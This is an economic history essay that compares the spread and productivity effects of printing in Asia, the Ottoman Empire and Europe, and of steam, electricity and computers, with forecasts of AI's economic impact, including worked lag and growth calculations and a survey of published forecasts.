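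Many societies outside Europe had printing. In *Printing Technologies and Book Production in Seventeenth-Century Japan*, Kornicki traces movable type in China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan, in the Tangut empire of what is now north-central China, and probably among the Uyghurs of Central Asia. Europe and the Ottoman Empire bring the total to eight, but economists have linked printing to a lasting economic break only in Europe. A forecaster who looks only at Europe therefore starts, in effect, from a base rate of 100%. Including all eight cases lowers that rate, but one in eight is still a poor estimate of the odds, because these societies learned from one another and some of them hardly used the technique.

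### Cheap printing without type in China

Woodblock printing probably began in China in the seventh century. A scribe wrote the text on thin paper, and a carver pasted the sheet face down on a wooden block and cut away everything except the writing. Printers then inked the block and pressed paper onto it by hand. Kornicki points out that printers needed no press or stock of type, so they could work with little capital wherever they found wood and skilled carvers.

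Bi Sheng invented movable type in China in the eleventh century, but Chinese printers went on using mostly woodblocks. *The great divergence and the economics of printing* (Angeles, 2016) uses an economic model to show that this was a rational choice for commercial printers, given the thousands of characters in written Chinese. But Angeles also finds that woodblocks did not make printing more expensive in China, so the script does not explain why China produced far fewer books than Europe.

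Demand may explain more, because ambitious families wanted books that prepared their sons for the imperial examinations, which led to government posts. *Long live keju! The persistent effects of China's civil examination system* compares 278 prefectures and finds that doubling the number of people per 10,000 who earned the highest degree between about 1368 and 1905 raised schooling in 2010 by 8.5%. That is about eight extra months if people averaged eight years of school.

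Chen, Kung and Ma's early version of the study, *Cultural Legacies of China's Imperial Exam System*, used access to the materials for block printing (ink, bamboo and mulberry) as an instrumental variable for examination success. This works only if those materials affected later schooling through the examinations alone. That is doubtful, since cheap books could also have helped people who never took the examinations.

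In *The Long Shadow of the Imperial Examination System*, Shi (2024) finds that the examinations drew talented people away from science and technology under the Ming and Qing dynasties. If so, printing may have helped to educate people in China without doing much to encourage invention.

*Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) estimates growth in both China and Europe. The dates in the table refer to decades.

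| Place and period | TFP growth per year | Growth in GDP per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| China, 980s–1120s | 0.13% | −0.09% |
| China, 1400s–1620s | −0.18% | 0.03% |
| China, 1690s–1840s | −0.10% | −0.30% |
| Britain, 1450s–1640s | −0.19% | −0.03% |
| Britain, 1690s–1830s | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Holland, 1540s–1620s | 0.78% | 0.87% |
| Holland, 1620s–1660s | −0.95% | −0.86% |

Between the 1450s and the 1640s, British productivity fell about as fast as China's did under the Ming, so these figures show no sign that Britain was gaining more from print. Holland did much better for a time, but Broadberry and Zhai attribute this to improvements in fishing, shipbuilding, water control and finance.

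The Chinese figures also conceal a boom in publishing. Broadberry and Zhai use the number of book titles to measure human capital, meaning the knowledge and skills of the population. Titles grew by 1.33% a year between the 1400s and the 1620s, or about eighteenfold, while the population grew by 0.32% a year. Human capital has a weight of 0.2 among the inputs, so the extra growth in titles lowers estimated TFP growth by:

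0.2 × (1.33 − 0.32) ≈ 0.20 percentage points a year

If human capital had grown only as fast as the population, the estimate would be 0.02% a year instead of −0.18%, so the calculation can't show whether books made China more productive. But GDP per person doesn't depend on that assumption, and it rose by only about 7% over the whole period. The exact growth in titles is uncertain because the series joins two sources, but a large increase in publishing clearly did not bring prosperity within two centuries.

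### State printing in Korea and a reversal in Japan

Around 1234, Korean printers used metal type to make 28 copies of a book on Confucian rites for government offices. At the prices the Ripoli Press charged in Florence, setting and printing each copy would have cost about 37 times as much as in Ripoli's run of 1,025. Actual Korean costs were different, but a government that wants a few dozen copies gains little from a technology that saves money on long print runs.

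The Korean state invested heavily in type all the same. It opened a Type Casting Office in 1403 and cast seventeen founts (complete sets of type) that century. King Sejong introduced an alphabet in 1443, but printers still needed many different pieces of type because Koreans write their letters in syllable blocks, and printers cast each block as a single piece. Hippe (2015), in *Why did the knowledge transition occur in the West*, estimates that a printer needed up to 2,350 different pieces, compared with 24 for the Roman alphabet.

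Hippe gives politics at least as much weight as the script. The Korean government kept a monopoly on printing and disapproved of selling books. Officials owed their status to years of studying classical Chinese and feared that wider reading would bring disorder. In Europe, power was divided between the Church and many competing rulers, so no single authority could stop private printers from looking for customers. Korea is the strongest evidence that metal type was not enough on its own. Competition between printers lowered book prices in Europe and was probably part of what made the invention valuable.

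Movable type reached Japan in the 1590s, when Jesuit missionaries brought a European press and Japanese armies looted type from Korea. Within fifty years, Japanese publishers had largely gone back to woodblocks. Kornicki attributes this to the small notes beside the text that readers relied on to help them with Chinese, which were much easier to carve than to set in type.

Japanese publishers gave up movable type but kept printing, so Japan counts as a failure in a reference class of movable type and a success in a reference class of printing technologies.

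### The Ottoman delay

Jewish exiles from Spain opened presses in Istanbul in the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. But the city's first printed book in Arabic script didn't appear until 1729, 279 years after Gutenberg's invention. The Ottomans were quick to adopt firearms, so general hostility to new technology can't explain the delay.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, look for the explanation in the ruler's finances. In their model:

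ruler's revenue = constant × θ × e^(γθ)

Here θ measures how productively people use a technology, starting from 1 if they don't use it at all. The other term, γ, measures its effect on the ruler's legitimacy, and is negative if the technology makes people less willing to pay taxes. Suppose printing could double the economy's taxable surplus, so that full use means θ = 2. Allowing it would multiply the ruler's revenue by 2 × e^γ:

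- If γ is −0.3, revenue rises by 48%, and the ruler allows printing.
- If γ is −1.2, revenue falls by 40%, and the ruler bans it, even though the country would be richer with it.
- If γ is between −0.5 and −1, the ruler does best by allowing only limited use.

Ottoman sultans relied on religious scholars to persuade people that the sultans had a right to rule. The scholars' authority depended on passing on knowledge by word of mouth, and printed books threatened that authority. European rulers had other sources of legitimacy by 1450, so they had less to lose from printing. By the eighteenth century the sultans could also rely on powerful local families, which made printing less dangerous to them.

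The model shows why a sultan might have wanted to ban printing, but there may not have been a ban. Historians long reported that two sultans outlawed printing on pain of death, one in 1485 and the other in 1515. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz 2017) argues that this was a rumour that began in early modern Europe, and nobody has found a copy of either decree. Coşgel and his co-authors accept that the decrees are doubtful, but reply that the wording of the sultan's permission to print in the 1720s implied that he was lifting an earlier restriction.

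Permission to print made surprisingly little difference. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, counts only 24 books printed in Istanbul between 1727 and 1800, in about 13,000 copies. Istanbul therefore printed about 180 copies a year, compared with an average of some 280,000 in Western Europe before 1500. Its average print run of about 540 was similar to Europe's in 1500, so the gap came mainly from the number of titles.

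Ayalon takes this as evidence that demand was weak in a society that valued recitation and personal teaching. But the permission excluded Islamic religious works, and religious books had been the mainstay of early European printing. Low literacy also held back demand, though it may have resulted partly from the scarcity of books.

Schwartz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), objects that scholars who now doubt that Ottoman sultans banned print still ask why the Ottomans did not print, and so still expect print to have transformed society. A forecaster who treats Europe's experience as the normal result of printing makes the same assumption.

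### Steam, electricity and computers

Later technologies have better productivity data. We can compare them using two lags, both measured from the first commercial version. The adoption lag ends when the technology supplied half the relevant power or reached half the relevant users in a leading country. The impact lag ends at the first clear effect on national productivity or, for electricity, on manufacturing productivity.

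| Technology | First commercial version | Half adoption | Adoption lag | First clear effect | Impact lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1776, Watt's engine | About 1830, industrial power | 54 years | After 1830 | More than 54 years |
| Electricity, US | 1882, Edison's New York power station | About 1919, factory power | 37 years | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers, US | 1951, UNIVAC | About 1997, workers using one at work | 46 years | 1995 | 44 years |

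Steam's half-adoption date comes from the historian John Kanefsky, who estimated that steam and water each supplied about 165,000 horsepower in Britain in 1830. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004) finds that steam contributed little to growth before that year. Its contribution peaked about a century after Watt's invention, because steam reached its potential only when high-pressure engines spread after 1850. Even then, its effect on annual growth was modest compared with that of computers and communications technology.

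Paul David explained why electricity was slow to raise productivity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, which turned the same system of shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft, and build lighter, single-storey factories. Owners had good reason to wait until their old factories wore out before making this change. David estimated that the spread of these smaller motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing total factor productivity in the 1920s.

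Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two thirds of the rise in US productivity growth in the late 1990s. But *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compares computing with steam and electricity and finds that its contribution to growth was already relatively large before 1995. Crafts concludes that the real puzzle is why economists expected more so soon. The 44-year lag is therefore the time until a visible surge, and smaller benefits came earlier.

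In the American cases, productivity growth sped up around the time the technology reached half of its potential users. The sample is too small to establish a rule, and all three technologies are famous because they succeeded.

The lags also depend on the starting date. Counting computers from the microprocessor of 1971 shortens the impact lag from 44 years to 24. Counting steam from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 lengthens it to more than 118 years. By the same definition, printing's adoption lag was less than 50 years, since by 1500 cities with a press held more than half of the urban population studied. But its effect on national productivity came at least 150 years after the invention, if it came at all.

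### Shorter waits, lasting gaps in use

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied a much larger sample in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner. The average wait fell from more than a century for steamships to less than two decades for personal computers and the internet. (These lags run to a technology's arrival in a country, so they are not comparable with the half-adoption lags in the table.)

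The data may somewhat exaggerate the trend, because they may not yet include the slowest adopters of a recent invention. The sample also contains only technologies that eventually spread widely, so it can't show how many inventions never did.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them. In their model, these two trends account for 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

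Printing followed a similar pattern. The Dutch printed far more books per person than the European average. A trend towards faster adoption is therefore good evidence that a new technology will arrive quickly, but weak evidence that its economic effects will arrive quickly too.

### The productivity J-curve

Electric factories needed new layouts, and computers needed new software and trained staff. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how such investments can distort productivity figures. Statisticians count a machine as output when a company buys it, but when employees spend a month redesigning how they work, statisticians count the hours and usually miss the value of the redesign, so productivity seems to fall. Later, the redesigned company produces more, and statisticians attribute the increase to total factor productivity (TFP) because they never recorded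 the investment behind it.

The error in any year is approximately:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (unmeasured investment ÷ output) × growth of that investment − (unmeasured capital's share of income) × growth of that capital

Suppose unmeasured investment equals 3% of output and is growing by 20% a year, while the capital it has created earns 2% of income and is growing by 10%. Measured growth is then too low by 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4 percentage points. Years later, the investment still equals 3% of output but is growing by only 2%, while the capital earns 6% of income and is growing by 5%. Measured growth is then too high by 0.30 − 0.06, or about 0.24 points. Measured productivity therefore dips below true productivity and later grows faster than it, which gives the J-curve its name.

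Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level after adjusting for unmeasured investments linked to computer hardware and software. They infer the size of these investments largely from companies' stock-market values, so the estimate would be too high if investors were too optimistic.

Forecasters can also easily invoke a J-curve for a technology that will never raise productivity, because the theory predicts disappointing figures at first. To support the claim, they need separate evidence that firms are retraining staff and reorganising work, and that the firms doing the most of this later become more productive.

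### Choosing the class without choosing the answer

A forecaster could compare AI with information technologies, general-purpose technologies or all inventions. Each class leads to a different forecast, so someone who already has a view can easily find a class that supports it.

Information technologies such as printing, the telegraph, television and computers resemble AI in what they do, and their economic record is mixed. By 1955 nearly two thirds of American homes had a television, but economists don't credit it with a surge in productivity. A forecaster who uses them as a reference class should expect AI to spread quickly and change how people learn and communicate, but be unsure whether it will visibly raise productivity.

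A reference class of general-purpose technologies gives a more confident forecast of a large effect after several decades, but economists usually identify these technologies in hindsight. The definition that Crafts (2003) uses in a working-paper version of the steam study requires that a technology eventually become widely used, which nobody can check while it is new. Putting AI in this class therefore assumes much of what the forecast is meant to establish.

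Using all inventions as the reference class would avoid this bias. Most patents earn little or nothing, so this class implies that any given invention will probably have no measurable effect on the economy. But AI reached most American adults within four years, which very few inventions do, so the failure rate of ordinary patents is weak evidence about AI's prospects.

A better approach is to define the class by features that people could have observed before they knew the outcome. The class might include every technology that greatly reduced the cost of producing or copying information and that many organisations had begun to use. Korean and Ottoman printing would then have to be considered alongside Gutenberg's, and television alongside the computer. A forecaster would still have to judge whether Korea's few government offices count as "many organisations", but could settle such questions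 before looking at the results.

If no single class is clearly right, the forecaster can take a weighted average across several. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of general-purpose technologies and 40% of information technologies eventually produced a visible rise in productivity. With equal weights, a new technology would have a 65% chance of producing one. With three quarters of the weight on information technologies, the chance would be 52.5%. Publishing the weights lets readers see how much of the forecast comes from the historical record and how much from the choice of class.

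## What forecast of AI do printing's numbers give?

If AI followed printing's timetable, it would first affect a country's productivity in 2167. Shortening the timetable to match AI's faster spread brings the date forward to 2130, 2044 or 2034, depending on how the forecaster measures the spread. Forecasts based on printing's figures for growth and cost depend just as much on the forecaster's choices.

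### How long would the wait be?

Both clocks can start with the first product on sale, Gutenberg's Bible in 1455 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Cities with presses pulled ahead after 1500, at least 45 years after the Bible. English productivity probably began to grow around 1600 (145 years) and sped up around 1810 (355 years). The calculation assumes that printing caused both changes in productivity, which nobody has shown:

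date for AI = late 2022 + printing's lag ÷ speed-up

With a speed-up of 1, the three dates are 2067, 2167 and 2377. AI has plainly spread faster than that, but there are several ways to say how much faster:

- Counted from the first product on sale, AI spread about 13 times as fast as printing (3.5 years compared with 45).
- Counted from a working invention, it spread 5.6 times as fast. This version starts AI's clock in 2017 and makes each of printing's lags five years longer.
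- AI-assisted work hours have grown by about 28% a year, and early printed editions grew by about 20%. The ratio of the growth rates in logarithms is ln 1.28 ÷ ln 1.20, or 1.35.
- AI's price fell about 146 times as fast as the price of books (23 months compared with 280 years for the same fall).

| Speed-up | Measure | Growth of adopting places | First effect on national productivity | Faster national growth |
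|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2067 | 2167 | 2377 |
| 1.35 | Growth in use | 2056 | 2130 | 2285 |
| 5.6 | Users, from the invention | 2026 | 2044 | 2082 |
| 13 | Users, from the first product | 2026 | 2034 | 2050 |
| 146 | Fall in price | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

The speed-up estimated from prices has already proved too high, because Carollo and colleagues find only a small effect on national productivity so far. If there is still no clear effect four years after ChatGPT's release, the speed-up must be below 145 ÷ 4, or about 36.

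Speed-ups between 1.35 and 36 still allow almost any forecast. The effect would arrive in 2030 with a speed-up of 20, in 2040 with 8.5, and in 2060 with 3.9. All three speed-ups are within the range, so we can't use printing's record to choose between these dates.

Faster adoption probably also does not shorten the wait for an economic effect by the same proportion. The IMF (2025) attributes the delays of earlier technologies to the reorganisation they required, and a firm can get access to a chatbot in an afternoon without reorganising any faster.

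One alternative is to drop printing's long second wait. With electricity and computers, the first clear effect came around when the technology reached half of its potential use. If the share of American work hours in which people use AI follows an S-shaped curve at its pace since 2024, it will reach half in about 2037. This forecast is at least based on how much people use AI, though it extends less than two years of data by more than ten years.

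### How much growth would there be?

Dittmar's main estimate is that cities with presses grew 0.19 log points more than similar cities between 1500 and 1600. Spread evenly over the hundred years, that is 0.0019 log points, or 0.19 percentage points, of extra growth a year. The estimate that uses distance from Mainz is 0.58 log points, or 0.58 percentage points a year.

Both figures apply only to cities that had a press. Of the 495 cities in the main comparison, 135 had one, so the average over all of them is:

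0.19 × 135 ÷ 495 ≈ 0.05 percentage points a year

The same dilution turns 0.58 into 0.16. A forecaster who expects every firm to adopt AI might prefer the undiluted 0.19, while one who thinks only a quarter of firms will ever make serious use of it would keep 0.05.

However, these are rates of population growth. A forecast for AI needs growth in output per person or per hour, and converting the first into the second requires a model of how people responded to prosperity before industrialisation.

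Dittmar mentions two such models. In Malthus's, population growth eventually cancels any rise in income. In the economist W. Arthur Lewis's, the countryside has more workers than its farms need, so a city can draw in labour without paying much more for it. In both, a more productive city gets bigger, but its people don't get much richer.

In Cantoni's example, a city that became 10% more productive ended up with 21% more people and the same income per person. If a present-day country became 10% more productive and its borders and birth rate stayed the same, its population would not change and income per person would rise by about 10%.

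The table therefore halves the population figures to get productivity, then spreads the gain over Western Europe's whole population. Fewer than 5% of Western Europeans lived in the 135 cities, and the last row assumes that the cities' residents earned the average income.

| What the figure measures | From 0.19 | From 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Population of cities with presses | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Population, average of all cities | 0.05 | 0.16 |
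| Productivity, average of all cities | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Productivity, Western Europe | 0.004 | 0.013 |

All figures are in percentage points a year and come from the same study of the same century. The largest is about 145 times the smallest.

There is also no good reason to keep printing's hundred-year timescale. If AI moves 13 times as fast as printing, its effects should take about eight years to build up, so 0.19 points a year becomes 2.4, and the estimate of 0.58 becomes 7.5. Shortening the wait without raising the growth rate would apply the speed-up to only half of the forecast.

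### What if AI does to work what printing did to books?

Cheaper books added about 0.11% to productivity in fifty years, because books took about 0.1% of spending and became about 1.10 log points cheaper. The same multiplication works for AI if one replaces books with the work that AI can do. Economists usually split the share of spending into parts:

TFP gain = exposed tasks' share of GDP × fraction of them worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs

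*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an MIT Stone Center page where readers can enter their own values, compares three papers that use versions of this formula: *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* by Daron Acemoglu (2024), *AI and Growth* by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), which gives scenarios to 2030. The last comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude.

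| Forecast | Exposed tasks | Worth automating | Saving | Labour's share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 log points | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Same, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 log points | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Same, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 log points | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

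(The gains in the last three rows come from the full model, so they differ slightly from the products of the four inputs.)

Even Acemoglu's forecast of AI's annual gain is about 30 times printing's, and Aghion and Bunel's is about 300 times. The forecasts are higher because AI takes over work worth a larger share of GDP, about 2.5% in Acemoglu's version (20% × 23% × 53.5%) and about 17% in Aghion and Bunel's, compared with 0.1% for books. The size of the saving doesn't explain the gap, because book prices fell by 67%, more than any of these forecasters assumes for AI.

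If AI cut costs by 67% rather than 27% on Acemoglu's share of work, the total would rise from 0.66% to 1.6%. If the saving stayed at 27% but the share were Aghion and Bunel's, the total would rise to 4.6%.

Acemoglu's share implies that AI would profitably take over 4.6% of tasks by value over ten years. That already looks low, since Americans were using AI in 6.3% of their work hours after three and a half years. If AI raised productivity in those hours by the 14% to 26% found in the call-centre and software trials, then with Acemoglu's labour share, TFP would already be 0.5% to 0.9% higher, as much as Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade. This comparison overstates AI's progress, because using AI for an hour is not the same as automating that hour.

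The formula can also give too much. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) took its saving from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, and projected how far better models would raise it:

19.9% × 175.1% × 57% ≈ 20% over ten years

One problem is that the paper treats all exposed tasks as worth automating, on the grounds that running AI costs next to nothing compared with professional wages. Restoring Acemoglu's figure of 23% for the share of exposed tasks worth automating gives a result of 4.6%.

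The paper also multiplies by the gain in productivity, but the formula uses the saving in cost, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who becomes 175% more productive does the same task at 1 ÷ 2.751, or 36%, of the old cost, a saving of 64%. If the mix of tasks in the economy stays fixed, as the paper assumes, total costs fall by 7.2% and output per unit of cost rises by 7.8%. The gain would get near 20% only if buyers shifted a large part of their spending to the work that had become cheaper.

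### How much can one case settle?

Printing alone gives a forecaster one wait, 145 years, but no way to estimate how far AI's wait might differ from it. Adding steam, electricity and computers lets the forecaster calculate a range.

In a 2003 working paper, Crafts puts the lag from Watt's engine to steam's main effect on productivity at about 80 years. The lag is about 40 years for electricity and about 44 for computers. Logarithms suit data like these because a lag can't be negative and the difference between 20 and 40 years matters more than the difference between 120 and 140.

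1. The logarithms of 145, 80, 40 and 44 are 4.98, 4.38, 3.69 and 3.78. Their average is 4.21, which corresponds to 67 years.
2. Their standard deviation is 0.597.
3. With only four cases, the standard deviation is itself uncertain. The t-distribution allows for this. For an 80% range and four cases, its multiplier is 1.64, compared with 1.28 for a very large sample.
4. The range extends 1.64 × 0.597 × √(1 + 1/4), or 1.09, on either side of the average. The 1 under the root stands for the variation of the new case and the 1/4 for the uncertainty of the average.
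5. Converted back into years, 4.21 − 1.09 gives 23 and 4.21 + 1.09 gives about 201.

This calculation gives an 80% chance that AI's first clear effect on national productivity will come between 2045 and 2223, and a 10% chance that it will come sooner.

The range depends heavily on which cases go in and how one dates them.

| Cases | Middle estimate, years | 80% range, years |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 67 | 23–201 |
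| Without printing | 52 | 23–118 |
| All four, computers from the microprocessor of 1971 | 58 | 14–244 |
| All four, printing's effect in 1810 | 84 | 13–532 |
| Printing and computers only | 80 | 3–1,918 |
| Printing only | 145 | None |

Printing alone gives no range, because the formula for the standard deviation divides by the number of cases minus one, which is zero here. Two cases give a range of 3 to 1,918 years, which includes almost any plausible forecast.

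Adding printing to the other three cases raises the top of the range from 118 years to 201 but hardly changes the bottom. Printing therefore adds very little to a forecast of whether AI could yield economic benefits within twenty years.

Printing adds more to the forecast if lags have been getting shorter. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the four lags against the dates of the first commercial versions predicts a lag of 35 years for a technology that arrived in 2022, with an 80% range of 20 to 59 years. Printing largely determines the slope because it came three centuries before the others, but its lag is also the least certain of the four. If the lag really ended in 1810, or if printing had no effect on national productivity, the slope means little.

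None of these ranges allows for the chance that the effect never comes.

### How do published forecasts compare?

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on growth use the task formula, and their results differ because they use different inputs. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), a paper for the OECD, applies the formula industry by industry. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (September 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, also uses it. That paper projects that AI will make GDP 1.5% larger by 2035, with the boost to growth fading once most of the suitable work has changed.

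| Forecast | Date | Method | Extra productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Task formula | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | 2025 | Tasks, with gradual adoption | 0.2 at its peak in 2032 |
| OECD | 2024 | Task formula by industry | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Task formula | 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Size of past surges | 0.8–1.3 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 2025 | Task formula, savings from experiments | 1.8 |
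| Korinek and colleagues | 2026 | Three scenarios | 0.12, 0.51 or 2.10 |

Printing's 0.05 to 0.58 points a year falls among the table's lower forecasts only by coincidence. The printing figures measure how fast town populations grew, and converting them into national productivity growth makes them far smaller than any forecast in the table.

Later technologies are a better check on the size of AI's effect. In the 2001 comparison, Crafts reports that computers and communications technology added about 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth until the mid-1990s and more than twice that in the late 1990s. Electricity's direct contribution in the 1920s was about 0.3 points. Redesigned factories also added 2.4 points to productivity growth in manufacturing, which made up about 30% of the economy, so electricity's total contribution was roughly 1.0 points. Steam's contribution never reached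 0.7 points. Acemoglu's forecast would therefore have AI adding much less to growth than computers did, while the extreme scenario would have it adding more than any of the three technologies did at its peak.

GDP growth can be much higher than these figures. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. The 2.10 points in the table are a six-year average from before the fastest growth, and they exclude the contribution of added capital. Korinek and colleagues don't say which scenario is most likely, but they report a survey of American adults whose median answers match the substantial scenario, in which GDP rises by 8% by 2030.

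People who work in AI often forecast extreme growth. Moll and Imas's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which says that growth could reach 30% or more. In October 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a singularity, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

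The economists Moll and Imas think AI's abilities are already exploding but that annual economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they decline to call it a forecast. They recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, while 16.6% multiplies it by ten.

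Moll and Imas accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth if machines can replace workers, because a shortage of labour then no longer limits what more machines can produce. But explosive growth also requires fast automation across the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on whatever AI has made cheap. Gregory Clark made the same point about demand for books. Moll and Imas have also bet that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than their argument, since they would still win it if growth reached 12%.

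The fastest forecasts are based on AI's own progress. In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave an over 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance at around 20% and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. They disagree mainly about how far AI can speed up AI research without more computing power. Patel, the host, expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). These dates are for AI's capabilities, and the economic effect could come later.

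Such views can change quickly. When Patel interviewed Erdil and a colleague in 2025, the opening part of the conversation was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. Erdil now expects something close to this in half that time.

Few of these forecasters use historical lags. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, compares AI with steam, electricity and computers, and finds that these technologies had large effects, though steam and electricity took a long time to produce them. The Spanish bank Santander also argues from history, noting that fewer than 10% of businesses used computers two decades after the microprocessor appeared. It expects AI to fall short of expectations in the short run and exceed them in the long run. The OECD paper bases its adoption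 rates partly on earlier technologies. Aghion and Bunel's second estimate takes the size of the surges from electricity and digital technology but leaves out the wait, applying them to the coming decade.

Acemoglu's formula contains no lag, and neither do the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, who assume a path for AI's abilities and work out the consequences. Moll and Imas write about "long and variable lags", but they derive them from obstacles in today's economy. Kokotajlo and Erdil argue about AI research and don't discuss earlier inventions.

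The economist Tom Cunningham collected forecasts of both kinds in October 2025 and sorted them into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap to AGI, which AI researchers expect and most economists do not. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups start from different beliefs, and reports that they stay far apart even when they have an incentive to agree. The choice of reference class is one such belief. People who group AI with steam and electricity will expect its economic impact to take decades, while those who think AI can replace workers altogether will see no reason to group it that way.

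Even the more cautious economists expect AI to affect the economy faster than printing, steam, electricity and computers did. Growth of 4–5% within 15 years would be a very clear effect by 2041, four years before the start of the 80% range based on those technologies. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 percentage points a year is easily consistent with that range, because nobody could detect so small a gain in the productivity statistics.

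## Where does the analogy between printing and AI break down?

Forecasters can use printing to estimate how fast AI will be adopted, how large its economic effect will be, or how long that effect will take to appear. All three estimates could be wrong because AI now does part of the research that improves it, so its progress could accelerate in a way that printing's never did. The other differences between the two technologies are mostly reasons to expect a larger effect from AI than from printing, and are weaker reasons to expect that effect sooner.

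### Copying text and carrying out tasks

A press copied text that somebody had written, and the copy was useful only once somebody read it. A merchant who bought a printed arithmetic textbook still had to study it and do the sums himself, whereas AI can do the sums and write up the result.

Because AI can do work itself, its economic effect should mainly be larger than printing's. Cheaper books directly affected only the roughly 0.1% of income that people spent on books. In the forecasts by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel, AI takes over work worth 2.5% and 17% of GDP respectively, which is 25 and 170 times as large a share. The delay should also be shorter, because people had to read books before they could use the knowledge in them. At the rate Queiró assumed, a city took nearly seven years to absorb half of what its new books contained.

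People still have to decide what AI should do and answer for the result. In the 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work before AI. If AI makes that third ten times faster and the rest doesn't speed up, the job takes 70% as long as before. Even if coding and debugging took no time, output would rise by only 50%.

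DeLong points to another limit, which is reading. If AI lets everyone write three times as fast, everyone also has three times as much to read. Someone who used to spend a share w of the day writing and the rest reading now needs this many days for the same round of work:

w/3 + 3 × (1 − w)

The total is less than one day only for a person who spent more than three quarters of the day writing. Someone who spent half the day writing would need 1.67 days. DeLong's rule assumes that people read everything themselves, so it weakens if they trust AI to read for them.

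### How quickly the technology improves

Printers in 1800 still mostly worked their presses by hand, much as Gutenberg had. Quality-adjusted book prices did fall by 1.7% a year for over a century, which LSE describes as a modern rate of productivity growth, but much of that fall came from competition and cheaper paper.

AI models change within months. METR tracks their "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimates that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicts slower growth once companies can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

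Faster improvement raises the likely size of AI's effect. Dittmar's estimate describes cities that used nearly the same machine for a century, while a forecast for AI has to cover a series of increasingly capable models. Faster improvement could also shorten or lengthen the delay. Firms may need to reorganise less to use better models, but a firm that expects a much better model next year has a reason to postpone redesigning its work around the current one.

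Models' reliability has also improved less than their accuracy. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy is reliable if it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, and a firm can safely hand those tasks over. If it instead fails unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, someone has to check everything it does.

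### Can AI speed up its own development?

Printing had a weak form of this feedback, since printed manuals eventually helped people learn to make type, but AI's is much stronger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–25. Research doesn't necessarily speed up as much as code output, but METR argues in a note that the eightfold rise plausibly makes Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

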